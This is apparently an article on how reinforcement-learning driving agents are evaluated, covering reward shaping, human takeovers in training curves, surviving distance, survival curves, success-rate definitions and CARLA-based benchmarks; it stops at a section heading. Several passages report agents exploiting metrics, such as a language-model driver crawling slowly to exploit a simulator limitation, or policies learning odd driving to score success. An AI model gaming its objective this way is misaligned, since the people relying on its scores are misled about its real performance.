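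The penalty is therefore not potential-based, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It may still be sensible. After a rescue, the agent can go on to collect 10 points at the goal, so without a penalty it might learn that the dangerous situation was harmless. With the penalty, the agent loses reward for a collision that the human prevented. Wu and colleagues also compared versions of their algorithm with and without its main components and concluded from the training curves that the penalty helped, which is better support for the penalty than the proof.

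Wu and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness. Their proof requires human judgement of the situation to stay the same, which they accept is hard to achieve in practice. One person's judgement varies with their mental and physical state, different people disagree, and nobody can accurately classify every image the agent might receive.

In theory, changing judgement is the less serious weakness. Bahrpeyma describes Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 extension of the original theorem, which lets the potential change during training. The guarantee holds as long as each step subtracts the same potential that the previous step added. A reward that omits this subtraction loses the guarantee, while one based on changing judgement could keep it. Moreover, an imitation model took over under fixed conditions in this experiment, so there was little variation between people or from day to day.

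Other researchers have also been wrong about such guarantees. According to Bahrpeyma, researchers proposed a method in 2015 for turning advice into a learned potential, but others later showed, mathematically and in experiments, that it could change the optimal policy.

The flaw in the proof has little effect on the scores Wu and colleagues published, because they left the penalty out of the training curves and no human took over during the tests. It does matter to anyone who relies on the theorem to justify reusing the penalty.

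### Points that the human earns

Even when the penalty is left out, the training curve still includes the task reward earned at every step while the human is driving, and this reward is counted as the agent's.

*Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for the size of this effect. In its experiments, 40 volunteers could take the steering wheel of a simulated car while it learned to change lanes and overtake. In one experiment, each volunteer guided the car in two ways: almost continuously, mainly in the first half of a training session, and intermittently throughout a session.

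| Type of guidance | Steps driven by the human | Average reward with guidance | Average reward without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 25% | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Intermittent | 14.9% | 0.07 | −0.42 |

Weighting each average by its share of the steps gives overall averages of about −0.20 and −0.35. Including the human steps therefore makes the agent look better by 0.06 to 0.07 points. This estimate is rough because rewards varied widely between volunteers, but it agrees with the paper's whole-session average of −0.21 for proficient volunteers, whose guided and unguided averages were the same as those in the first row.

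The reward during guidance depends heavily on the volunteer's proficiency. Proficient volunteers averaged −0.03 while guiding, but non-proficient volunteers averaged −0.46, hardly better than the −0.49 their agents achieved alone. A training curve that includes guided steps therefore partly measures the volunteer's skill.

Another experiment in the same study shows that guidance can hide differences between algorithms. The researchers took agents that had already learned to drive and trained them for 10 more episodes with human guidance, then 20 without it. The experiment used no shaping reward, so leaving one out of the reported reward could not have revealed these differences.

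| Algorithm | Average reward during the guided episodes | Average reward after guidance ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL, the researchers' own method | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| IA-RL, which also imitates the human | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| HI-RL, which does not imitate the human | 1.03 | 0.19 |

The three algorithms performed almost identically in guided episodes. HI-RL lost most of its reward once the guidance was removed, although its results varied widely between participants (standard deviation 1.01). Reporting only the guided episodes would have suggested that all three worked equally well.

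The same problem affects the training curves in the experiment with PHIL-TD3. The imitation model drove some of the steps for the three guided algorithms but none for vanilla TD3. Vanilla TD3 did clearly worse than the others in training, but Wu and colleagues describe it as competitive with IA-TD3 and HI-TD3 in the tests, where every policy drove alone. This would be expected if the imitation model's steps had raised the guided algorithms' training curves, but random exploration during training could also have made vanilla TD3 look worse than it was.

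The comparison is still unfair when the conditions for a takeover are fixed, because an agent that drives badly triggers more takeovers, and the human's driving then raises its curve more. The surviving distance contains no shaping reward, but during training it also includes metres that the human drove.

Averaging only the steps without human driving would introduce a new bias, because people take over at difficult moments and the remaining steps would be easier than the task as a whole. Testing the finished policy without a human avoids both problems, which is a good reason to give Wu and colleagues' tests more weight than their curves.

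### Speed and steering terms

Even without the intervention penalty, the reported reward may include other shaping rewards, such as the speed penalty in the left-turn reward. Wu and colleagues treat a short journey time as a secondary goal and say that the reward function implies it. But the target speed is only a proxy for journey time, because the penalty also applies to a car that drives faster than the target and arrives sooner.

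The steering term in the congestion task is easier to justify as part of the task reward, since passengers notice sudden steering, but a direct measure of discomfort would be clearer. In their tests, Wu and colleagues measured sideways acceleration, which is closer to what a passenger feels than changes in the steering angle are.

Shaping terms are common. According to Li and colleagues, rewards for following another car or keeping in lane are usually designed around desired speed. Knox and colleagues identify shaping terms by asking whether a term measures a desired outcome or describes a way of achieving one. Fuel cost is an outcome, and an agent that uses more fuel to avoid a collision improves the overall result if the terms are weighted correctly. Staying in the centre of the lane is a way of driving, so an agent that earns more reward for it may drive worse overall, for example by refusing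 to move over for a cyclist.

By this standard, 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues surveyed used shaping rewards, and two more arguably did. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective when a paper does not discuss shaping. Still, many of the examples are hard to see as outcomes. They include rewards for passing other vehicles, staying in the same lane, keeping far from other cars and steering straight at all times. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

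Eight of the 13 publications were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping reward from its task reward or discussed whether the shaping might change the optimal policy. Only two acknowledged that they used shaping. One of these, on a racing game, also reported that the car took poor lines through bends partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the centre of the track.

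### Reporting both returns

Knox and colleagues recommend that researchers define task rewards and shaping rewards separately and report both the true return and the shaped return. The true return, which is the sum of the task rewards alone, measures how well the agent does what people want. The shaped return measures how well the algorithm maximised the reward it was given.

Both the shaped return and the true return are needed to find out why an agent drives badly. If the shaped return is high and the true return is low, the algorithm has optimized the reward it was given, and the shaping reward is at fault. If both are low, the algorithm may have failed to learn, and changing the reward may not help. Most of the eight papers did not compare policies by return, and only three reported it. Knox and colleagues complain that this hides whether frequent collisions came from a poor algorithm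 or a poor reward.

A full report would also list the sum of each reward term separately. Readers who disagree about whether speed or lane position counts as an outcome could then calculate the return they prefer. This requires no new experiments, since the simulator already calculates every term at every step.

Researchers who compare shaping rewards also need a measure that excludes them, because an average reward that includes the shaping terms cannot show whether shaping made a difference. The study with 40 volunteers compared episode lengths, which averaged 55.4 steps without shaping and 57.2 and 61.0 with two kinds of shaping. The researchers concluded that shaping made no significant difference.

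More recent papers do not always separate the parts of the reward. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to escape from behind slow traffic. At each step without an accident, the reward is a weighted average of terms for speed, staying in the centre of the lane and steering gently. The paper reports one "accumulated reward" that combines these terms with the accident penalty. A run succeeds if the car overtakes the slow vehicle ahead and stays in front of it.

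| Driver | Success rate | Average speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Accumulated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained to stay close to a hand-written rule | 0% | 10.87 | 1,631 | 26.77 |
| The hand-written rule itself | 100% | 11.51 | 1,727 | 24.70 |
| Final agent, also trained on recorded drives by the rule | 100% | 12.55 | 1,854 | 44.92 |

None of the three collided in the tests. The first agent never overtook the slow vehicle, yet it earned more reward than the rule, which succeeded every time and drove faster and further. This is odd because speed carries 94% of the weight in the reward. The rule may have lost reward for its lane position while changing lanes, or its speed may have varied in a way that the average doesn't show. Reporting the sum of each of the three reward terms would show which explanation is right.

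Zhang and colleagues also add 2 points to the reward for every action in the recorded drives they train on. They call this bonus "reward shaping" and do not apply it in tests. The reported reward therefore excludes the bonus but still includes the lane-centring term, which Knox and colleagues would also count as shaping. Wu and colleagues treat the speed term similarly.

Other recent studies differ in how much they rely on the return. Xie and Liu chose which policies to test by a single return that combines closeness to other vehicles with speed. Charraut and colleagues instead scored their agents on metrics separate from the return. This allows a fair comparison between the agents, but without the returns, readers cannot tell how well each agent maximised its training reward.

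## Surviving distance

Wu and colleagues define surviving distance as the number of metres the car drives before it reaches the goal or collides. Unlike the return, this metric does not depend on reward weights.

In the congestion task, PHIL-TD3 and IA-TD3 had similar reward curves, and both did better than HI-TD3 and vanilla TD3. But PHIL-TD3 ended with the longest surviving distance, while IA-TD3 levelled off at about the same distance as HI-TD3.

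Wu and colleagues do not explain why they measure surviving distance, but their reward formula suggests a reason. Apart from the steering term, a collision scores −10 whether it happens after 10 metres or after 70. Surviving distance therefore shows improvement when agents still crash but get further first. It also leaves out the steering term, which can blur differences between agents in the reward curve. Since the agent controls only the steering in this task, it can get further only by avoiding the other cars for longer.

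### Test results close to the maximum

The table shows the mean surviving distance in metres and its standard deviation over 50 test runs. The nominal maximum is 21 metres for the left turn and 80 metres for the congestion task. Successful runs end slightly beyond these distances, probably because the car crosses the finish between two time steps.

| Driver | Left turn | Left turn, more traffic | Congestion | Congestion, more traffic |
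|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHIL-TD3 | 21.28 ± 0.02 | 21.29 ± 0.02 | 80.15 ± 0.08 | 77.29 ± 11.55 |
| IA-TD3 | 20.37 ± 2.58 | 19.46 ± 3.03 | 79.26 ± 5.90 | 78.39 ± 7.66 |
| HI-TD3 | 20.87 ± 1.76 | 19.90 ± 2.65 | 76.27 ± 16.00 | 73.57 ± 18.49 |
| Imitation model that gave the guidance | 20.70 ± 1.82 | 20.90 ± 1.21 | 80.11 ± 0.07 | 75.15 ± 15.20 |

In the ordinary left turn, the mean surviving distances of PHIL-TD3 and IA-TD3 differ by only 4%, but their standard deviations differ by a factor of more than 100. A crash halfway through one of its 50 runs would have lowered PHIL-TD3's mean by only 0.2 metres but raised its standard deviation from 0.02 to about 1.5 metres. All 50 runs therefore reached the end or came within centimetres of it.

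The spread also gives a minimum number of failures. If successful runs end at distance L, the mean is a metres below L and the standard deviation is s, then:

share of runs that end early ≥ a² / (a² + s²)

The share equals this minimum when all the failed runs end at the same point. For IA-TD3, a is 0.91 and s is 2.58, so the minimum is 11%, which means at least 6 of the 50 runs failed. This assumes that a successful run is 21.28 metres long, the figure for PHIL-TD3. With the nominal 21 metres, the minimum would be 3 runs.

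Wu and colleagues write that PHIL-TD3 had the highest average distance and the lowest variance. In the congestion task with more traffic, however, IA-TD3 had a higher average and a lower variance, although the 1.1-metre difference between the means could easily be chance. They also report that PHIL-TD3 had the highest success rate in every scenario. If so, PHIL-TD3 failed less often than IA-TD3 in this test, but its failures came earlier in the run. Over 50 runs, failures reduced the total distance by about 143 metres for PHIL-TD3 and 88 metres for IA-TD3. These losses would result from, for example, three PHIL-TD3 crashes after an average of 32 metres and four IA-TD3 crashes after an average of 58 metres.

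### The ceiling set by the route

A successful run shows only that the car can drive at least as far as the goal. Had the run continued, the car might have crashed 10 metres later or driven another 1,000 kilometres.

Let S(x) be the share of runs that get past x metres without failing. Plotted against distance, S(x) is a survival curve. Each metre of the route adds to the mean in proportion to the share of runs that drive it, so on a route of length L:

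mean surviving distance = ∫₀ᴸ S(x) dx

The mean is therefore the area under the survival curve up to the goal. Suppose that the car fails at a constant rate of h per metre. Then S(x) = exp(−hx), and the area is:

mean surviving distance = (1 − exp(−hL)) / h

The share of runs that fail before the goal is 1 − exp(−hL). When failures are rare, this share is close to hL, and the mean surviving distance is close to L × (1 − hL/2). A failed run then covers about half the route on average, so the mean falls below the route length by only about half the percentage of runs that fail. IA-TD3's mean in the left turn is 4.3% below the maximum, which corresponds to 8.4% of runs failing, or about 4 out of 50.

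That is fewer than the minimum of 6 calculated from the spread, so the constant rate does not fit if successful runs end at 21.28 metres. A constant rate would also produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 metres, not 2.58. IA-TD3 probably failed more often than the model implies, but later in the run. This makes sense in a left turn, because the car has to leave the side road before it meets traffic.

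The ceiling also makes it hard to tell good policies apart. On an 80-metre route, a policy that crashes once per kilometre would average 76.9 metres, and one that crashes once per 100 kilometres would average 79.97. The second policy crashes a hundredth as often, but its mean is only 4% higher. PHIL-TD3 scored the maximum in all three of its left-turn tests, including one with added noise, but the tests cover only 3.2 kilometres of driving in total.

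### Survival curves for cut-off runs

Statisticians call a cut-off measurement right-censored. *Private and Collaborative Kaplan-Meier Estimators* (2023) gives two causes: someone leaves a study for an unrelated reason, or the study ends before the event happens. A run that reaches the goal resembles the second case.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is the standard way to draw a survival curve from such data. At each distance where a failure occurs, it compares the number of failures there, d, with the number of runs still going just before, n. The estimated chance of getting past distance x is a product over all the failure points up to x:

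S(x) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Suppose a policy drives five routes of 500 metres and five of 1 kilometre. It completes all the short routes but crashes on two of the long ones, at 300 and 800 metres. The Kaplan-Meier curve falls from 1 to 0.9 at 300 metres, where one of the ten runs crashes. The five short runs end at 500 metres and are no longer counted after that, but they don't lower the curve. At 800 metres, one of the four remaining runs crashes, so the curve falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The area under the curve up to 1 kilometre is 885 metres. The plain average distance is only 660 metres, mainly because half the routes were short.

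The method adds little when every route has the same length. *Too much information* (2022), a study of logic-solving software, notes that the estimate is just the share of survivors if nothing is censored. The same is true up to the goal if every successful run ends at the same distance, as in the tests of Wu and colleagues. No method can recover what would have happened beyond the longest route.

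Researchers have drawn survival curves for several kinds of vehicle. *LaND* (2020), which trained a robot to drive along pavements, plots the share of runs that got past each distance before a person had to take over. A third of LaND's runs went further than 50 metres and one went further than 400, while no run using a rival method got past 50.

*survAIval* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2023) applied the Kaplan-Meier estimate to drives in CARLA, using time instead of distance. One person drove seeing only the output of a neural network that labels parts of a camera image as road, vehicles, pedestrians and so on. A second person saw the normal image and took over in dangerous situations. A drive ended at the takeover or after 600 seconds, and about 70% of the 160 drives ended without a dangerous situation. For a network trained only on clear weather and tested in clear weather, rain, fog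 and darkness, the estimated chance of avoiding a takeover was 63% after 300 seconds and 43% after 600.

Their figures from an earlier experiment suggest that the average can come out too low without such a method. The drivers covered 121 kilometres with 13 takeovers, or 9.3 kilometres per takeover, but the reported average is 7.7. Averaging only the stretches that ended in a takeover would explain the difference, because it leaves out the distance driven after the last takeover.

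The estimate assumes that censored runs would have failed at the same rate as the runs still under way. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) discusses this problem using real traffic data on how long a conflict with the car ahead lasts after a driver takes over from an assistance system. Of the 2,031 conflicts, 772 are censored because the sensors no longer track the car ahead. That car may have left the lane, which could end the conflict, or the recording may have a gap. If the loss of tracking is related to how dangerous the conflict was, the estimate is biased.

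### A stall and a crash at the same point

Policies A and B have these mean surviving distances on their 1 km route:

A: (90 × 1,000 + 8 × 500 + 2 × 300) / 100 = 946 metres

B: (75 × 1,000 + 2 × 500 + 23 × 300) / 100 = 829 metres

Policy A scores well above policy B although it collides four times as often. If its eight collisions had been harmless stops at the same point, its score would still be 946 metres. In this example, the metric even penalises stalls more heavily than crashes because the stalls happen earlier. A stall at 300 metres loses 700 metres, while a crash at 500 metres loses 500. Stalls account for 161 of the 171 metres by which B falls short of the full route.

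Researchers who care mainly about crashes could treat a stall as a cut-off run instead of a failure. Policy A has 98 runs still going at 500 metres, of which 8 crash, so its estimated chance of driving the kilometre without a collision is 90/98, or 92%. Policy B has 77 runs left, of which 2 crash, so its estimated chance is 75/77, or 97%. The areas under the curves are 959 metres for A and 987 metres for B, which reverses the ranking.

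This calculation assumes that the stalled cars would have crashed no more often than the others if they had kept going. This assumption is doubtful if a policy stops because it cannot handle the traffic ahead. It is safer to report separate curves for crashes and stalls, along with the number of runs that ended each way.

### Driving in circles and standing still

A car can also score well on distance without getting anywhere. Delavari and colleagues define driving distance as the length of the path the vehicle travels. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, likewise add up the path length in each episode. Their episodes end early if the car collides, strays more than 3 metres from its lane, or moves at under 1 kilometre per hour for 90 seconds. A car that kept circling the same block in its lane would avoid all three and add distance with every lap.

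Measuring progress towards the goal avoids giving a car credit for driving in circles. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics* describes an old benchmark that reports the average distance towards the goal. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) follows each drive until the first failure, such as a collision or leaving the road, and finds the point on a reference path closest to the car's final position. The score is the share of the path up to that point, so a car that returns to the start gets no credit for the loop. The difference between distance driven and progress hardly matters in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, because the left-turning car follows a planned path and the car in congested traffic has no room to circle.

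Time survived has a different weakness, since a stationary car can score well. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) counts the steps an agent completes without colliding or leaving the road, up to 400, so a parked car would get the maximum score if nothing hit it. The paper lists this count as a safety metric and reports average speed separately, which would show that the car had not moved.

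Episode length is harder to interpret when an episode also ends at the goal. In the experiments with 40 volunteers, Wu and colleagues describe episode length as an accurate measure of the ability to complete the task. During training, IA-RL had a better average reward than HI-RL (−0.550 against −0.586) but shorter episodes (78.0 steps against 81.5). HI-RL's longer episodes do not necessarily mean that it got further. A car that finishes a 100-metre course at 10 metres per second takes 10 seconds, while one that crashes after 60 metres at 4 metres per second lasts 15.

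Reporting distance and stalled time together helps distinguish slow driving from good driving. In *CRRL* (2026), which studies vehicles that get stuck, a new training method raised distance from 36 to 67 metres and cut stalled time by 83%.

### Distance and time between failures

If a run continues after a failure, researchers can divide the total distance by the number of failures, so the route length no longer limits the result. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) uses this measure in the simulator's first benchmark, where collisions and other infractions did not end an episode.

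When distance was calculated separately for each type of infraction, the ranking of the agents depended on the type. In a town that the agents had not seen in training, the reinforcement learning agent drove 2.55 kilometres between collisions with pedestrians, compared with 1.88 for an agent that imitated human drivers and 1.40 for a conventional system of separate modules. But the reinforcement learning agent hit a stationary object every 230 metres and reached its goal in only 2% of runs, compared with 38% for the imitation agent and 24% for the modular system.

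A benchmark also needs a rule for counting an infraction that continues. If a car stays off the road, the old CARLA benchmark by default counts another infraction after 20 more frames. For a collision with a pedestrian, the wait is 100 frames. Changing these settings would change the distance between infractions even if the car drove exactly the same way.

When no failure occurs, the total distance driven is only a lower bound on the distance between failures. For one agent and weather condition, Dosovitskiy and colleagues correctly report "> 57" kilometres between incidents of driving on the pavement. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), which trained a full-sized car on a 250-metre stretch of road, reports metres per human takeover. One model needed a single takeover and scored 143.2 metres. A better model needed none, and the table shows only a dash. The reward was the distance driven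 without a takeover, so the agent trained on nearly the same quantity that the paper reports.

Metres per takeover also depend on the supervising driver, since a nervous driver takes over sooner. Takeovers recur during driving on public roads, and *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models these repeated events in Californian test reports.

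Distance per collision is the total distance driven divided by the number of collisions. Policy A drove 94.6 kilometres with 8 collisions, or 11.8 kilometres per collision. Policy B drove 82.9 kilometres with 2, or 41.5 kilometres per collision. By this measure B performs much better, although two collisions are too few for a precise estimate.

Time between collisions can give another ranking. *DriveVLM-RL* reports the average number of time steps between collisions during training for 12 methods. The highest average, 869,244 steps, belongs to VLM-SR, which rewards an agent when the camera image matches a verbal description of the goal. But its car averaged only 1.5 kilometres per hour and 53 metres per episode, and it had the fourth-worst rate of collisions per kilometre.

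Even the time figures are hard to reconcile. The same table gives VLM-SR 0.192 collisions per 1,000 steps, which implies a collision about every 5,200 steps, not every 869,244. The researchers must have used different driving data or a different kind of average for each figure. Publishing the total steps, total distance and number of collisions for each method would let readers check both figures.

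## Success rate

Unlike surviving distance, success rate gives a failed run no credit for the distance it covered. The definition of success can therefore determine which policy ranks first.

### Four conditions for success

Papers differ in what they count as a successful run. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest condition, which is that the agent reaches its destination, even if it bumps into pedestrians on the way. The agents are vision-language models, which take images and text as input, steering a simulated robot along pavements and crossings. Wasif and colleagues require a car to reach the goal without a collision. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not require reaching a goal, only finishing the episode without a collision. The strictest condition, described in *SafeDrive* (2026), is to reach the goal in time without any infraction,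 such as running a red light.

| Condition | Example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | Xu and colleagues | 90% | 75% |
| Goal reached without a collision | Wasif and colleagues | 90% | 75% |
| Episode finished without a collision | Anvar and colleagues | 92% | 98% |
| Goal reached without any infraction | *SafeDrive* | at most 90% | at most 75% |

Policy B has the higher success rate if an episode only has to finish without a collision, because its 23 stalls then count as successes. The last row gives upper limits because the example doesn't include minor infractions. If A ran a red light in 16 of its 90 successful runs and B never did, B would lead 75% to 74%.

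The top two rows agree only because a collision ends the run in this example. If every car could drive on after a collision and still arrive, A would reach the goal in 98% of runs and B in 77%. The rule for ending an episode is therefore part of the definition of success, and it can differ even within one simulator. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) and *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) both use MetaDrive. The first defines success as reaching the destination and ends an episode at a collision, so every success is also free of collisions. In the second, a car can hit another vehicle or leave the road and carry on, so reaching the destination would be a much easier test.

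Xu and colleagues also report a stricter measure, "safe success", which rules out collisions, traffic violations and contact with hazards such as oil patches. Their eight models reached the destination in 94.4% of runs but did so safely in only 0.7%. On the most crowded routes, they also compared freezing the simulated world while a model chose its next action with letting the world keep moving, though the instructions to the models also differed slightly between the two conditions.

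| | World frozen during decisions | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Collisions rose twelvefold in the moving world, mostly because people and objects ran into the robot while it waited for the model's decision. The moving world still looks slightly easier if only arrivals are counted. The strict measure, however, can hardly rank the eight models, because they almost always fail.

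### How NoCrash changed the definition

The first CARLA benchmark, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017, counted a success whenever the agent reached its destination within a time limit. It recorded collisions separately and allowed agents to ignore traffic lights and speed limits.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, objected that this mostly tested skills such as lane keeping and right-angle turns. They also pointed out that infractions are hard to count when the car drives on afterwards. If a car leaves the road and then hits a wall, it is unclear whether that counts as one fault or two.

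In the NoCrash benchmark, the car must reach its goal within a time limit, and any collision above a fixed magnitude ends the run as a failure. The benchmark has three levels of traffic, up to a dense city scene with many pedestrians. The table shows success rates for CILRS, a neural network that NoCrash's creators trained to drive by imitating an automated driver.

| Test | Familiar town and weather | New town and weather |
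|---|---|---|
| 2017 benchmark, hardest task | 92% | 90% |
| NoCrash, empty town | 97% | 90% |
| NoCrash, regular traffic | 83% | 56% |
| NoCrash, dense traffic | 42% | 24% |

The collision rule explains only part of the fall from 92% to 42%, because the dense scene is also much harder to drive through. In addition, the 2017 benchmark scores are the best of five training seeds, while the NoCrash scores are averages over three runs.

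In NoCrash, running a red light does not count as a failure. In the empty town, under familiar conditions, CILRS crossed 47% of traffic lights on red and still achieved a 97% success rate. In the new town and weather, it crossed 64% on red. CILRS's success rate would be far lower under the condition that *SafeDrive* describes.

Researchers can also change a benchmark's content while keeping its name. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) adopted NoCrash because the 2017 benchmark ignored collisions, but left out the pedestrians due to limitations in its version of CARLA. Removing pedestrians makes the test considerably easier, since 24% of CILRS's runs in dense traffic under familiar conditions ended in a collision with one.

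### Stalls and time limits

If success requires reaching the goal, a stall counts as a failure. This is the main advantage of success rate over collision rate, which is zero for a car that never moves and is never hit.

Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS on either 10 or 100 hours of recorded driving and tested both versions in an empty town with new streets and weather.

| Training data | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
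|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 90.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 100 hours | 55.3% | 2.7% | 42.0% |

The 100-hour version collided half as often, but it failed to arrive in nearly half its runs. It would even score higher under the condition that Anvar and colleagues use, 97.3% to 94.7%. Codevilla and colleagues attribute many stalls to what they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car usually stays still the next moment, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, and the car may never start again once it has stopped.

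The time limit determines how many slow runs count as failures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues set it to the time needed to drive the best route at 10 kilometres per hour, or six minutes per kilometre. A longer limit can help a car that is waiting for a gap in traffic, but not one that never restarts. If 20 of policy B's 23 stalled cars were waiting for a gap, a longer limit would raise B's success rate to 95%. B would then overtake policy A, which could reach at most 92% even if both its stalled cars arrived.

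*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two sets of rules for Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. One penalises slow driving in the main score, while the other relaxes the time limit and reports speed separately. Researchers who quote a Bench2Drive result should therefore specify which rules it was scored under.

### What a yes-or-no result leaves out

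Success rate counts scraping a parked van at walking pace and hitting a pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour equally, as one failure each. Reporting collision severity separately captures the difference. *DriveVLM-RL*, for example, reports a collision severity of 1.75 kilometres per hour, compared with 10.09 for the best competing method that also used a vision-language model.

Benchmarks also need to set how hard a collision must be to count. The old CARLA benchmark software has a lower default threshold for pedestrians (300) than for vehicles (400), and users can change both. In a benchmark like NoCrash, raising the threshold would turn some failures into successes without any change in the driving.

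Success rate can also hide differences in how policies fail. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the vehicles. One version used no human data. Another was also trained to stay close to 30 minutes of recorded human driving. The researchers tested both among vehicles that replayed recorded human drives. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

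| | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Collisions caused by the policy | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The policy with human data caused a third as many collisions but left the road more often, so the two success rates are almost identical. None of these figures include near misses. In one illustrated drive, the policy without human data drives through narrow gaps, while the other waits for traffic to pass. Both drives count as successes if the car arrives, whether it missed other cars by 10 centimetres or by 2 metres.

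The success rate also does not show how the car reached its goal. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that an agent trained only to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

Success rate can also hide differences in speed. Anvar and colleagues compared a reinforcement learning agent with Gemma3-12B, a language model that chose driving actions from a text description of the traffic. On a simulated motorway, the reinforcement learning agent avoided collisions in 79% of 100 episodes at an average speed of about 26 metres per second. Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 94%, but it averaged about 20.5 metres per second and never changed lanes. It had been instructed to aim for about 30 metres per second when this was safe.

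The researchers explain that driving at the lowest feasible speed exploits a limitation of the simulator, because a slow car interacts less with other vehicles. They conclude that success rate alone cannot adequately describe safe or effective driving. This is especially true of their definition, which does not penalize a car for failing to make progress. Slow driving helped much less when the car had to handle merging traffic, where Gemma3-12B succeeded in 75% of episodes and the learning agent in 73%.

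### Short and long routes

A longer route gives a car more chances to fail. If a policy succeeds on a share p of short routes, and each stretch of road is an independent trial, its success rate on a route n times as long is:

success rate on the long route = pⁿ

Bench2Drive routes are only about 150 metres long. A policy that succeeds on 90% of them would complete about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of 1.5-kilometre routes made by joining ten together. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) argues that such short routes do not adequately test long-term planning.

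The same formula shows how route length would affect policies A and B:

| Route length | Policy A | Policy B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 98% | 96% | 3 points |
| 1 km | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 10 km | 35% | 6% | 29 points |

The ranking of the two policies stays the same, but on the shortest route their success rates are almost equal. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the route length, just as a return is hard to interpret without the reward function.

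The 35% figure assumes that each stretch carries an independent 10% risk of failure. Suppose instead that a policy drives perfectly in nine of ten equally common kinds of weather and always fails in the other. If the weather stays the same for the whole drive, the policy succeeds on 90% of routes, whether short or long. The 35% figure also describes a drive with ten hazards in 1.5 kilometres, because every Bench2Drive route contains one safety-critical scenario. Ordinary roads usually have fewer hazards over that distance.

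Longer routes can also be harder in other ways. In the 2017 benchmark, the reinforcement learning agent completed 89% of straight routes in the training town, which averaged 200 metres. Based on length alone, the formula predicts 64% on the general navigation routes, which averaged 770 metres, but the agent completed only 14%. Turns are the likely reason, because its success rate had already dropped to 34% on 400-metre routes with a single turn. The agent that imitated human drivers coped better with turns, completing 86% of the navigation routes compared with a predicted 82%. The formula is a useful warning about short routes, but it cannot reliably convert a score from one benchmark to another.

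### The mix of easy and hard scenarios

An overall success rate is an average over the scenarios in the test, so it depends on how many of them are easy. Under familiar conditions, CILRS succeeded in 97% of NoCrash runs in the empty town, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. With equal numbers of runs in each, its overall success rate would be 74%. It would be 90% if 80% of the runs took place in the empty town, and 52% if 80% took place in dense traffic, with the remaining runs split evenly in both cases.

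The mix of scenarios can also change which policy scores highest. Bench2Drive has 220 routes covering 44 scenario types. The benchmark groups these types into five driving skills and calculates a success rate for each (*BLUE*, 2026). *TrajWAM* (Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates for its own driving model and for DeepSight, an earlier model.

| | TrajWAM | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|
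| Success rate over all routes | 75.5% | 71.4% |
| Success rate in emergency braking | 65.0% | 78.3% |
| Average of the five skills | 69.9% | 70.2% |

TrajWAM has the higher success rate if every route counts equally, and DeepSight is narrowly ahead if every skill does. Neither weighting reflects how often the situations occur on real roads. The results for individual skills are more useful. TrajWAM succeeded in 82% of overtaking routes but only 50% of those where it had to give way, and the second figure matters to anyone choosing a policy for streets with many emergency vehicles or unprotected crossings.

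### Scores close to the ceiling

Success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a benchmark becomes less useful as policies approach that limit. In 2017, no agent that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested reached 90% on the hardest task. Two years later, CILRS reached at least 90% in three of the four combinations of town and weather. NoCrash, a harder test, again left some room for improvement.

Success rates on Bench2Drive are also getting close to the maximum. *Comfortably Stuck* measured 86% for TFv6, a recent model that learned from cameras and laser scanners, and 91% for PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with privileged access to the simulator's data. The only reinforcement learning policy in that comparison, the CaRL agent of Jaeger and colleagues, succeeded on 57% of routes, which leaves reinforcement learning more room to improve.

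When success rates are close to 100%, the failure rate is easier to interpret. An improvement from 98% to 99% success looks small but halves the failure rate.

A high score may also come partly from familiarity with the test environment. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* points out that models encounter Bench2Drive's test environments during training, so their scores do not show how well they would drive in an unknown town. In the 2017 benchmark, the imitation agent's success rate on the navigation routes fell from 86% in the training town to 40% in a new one, even though the new town's routes were less than half as long, which should have made them easier.

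### A car that ignores its sensors

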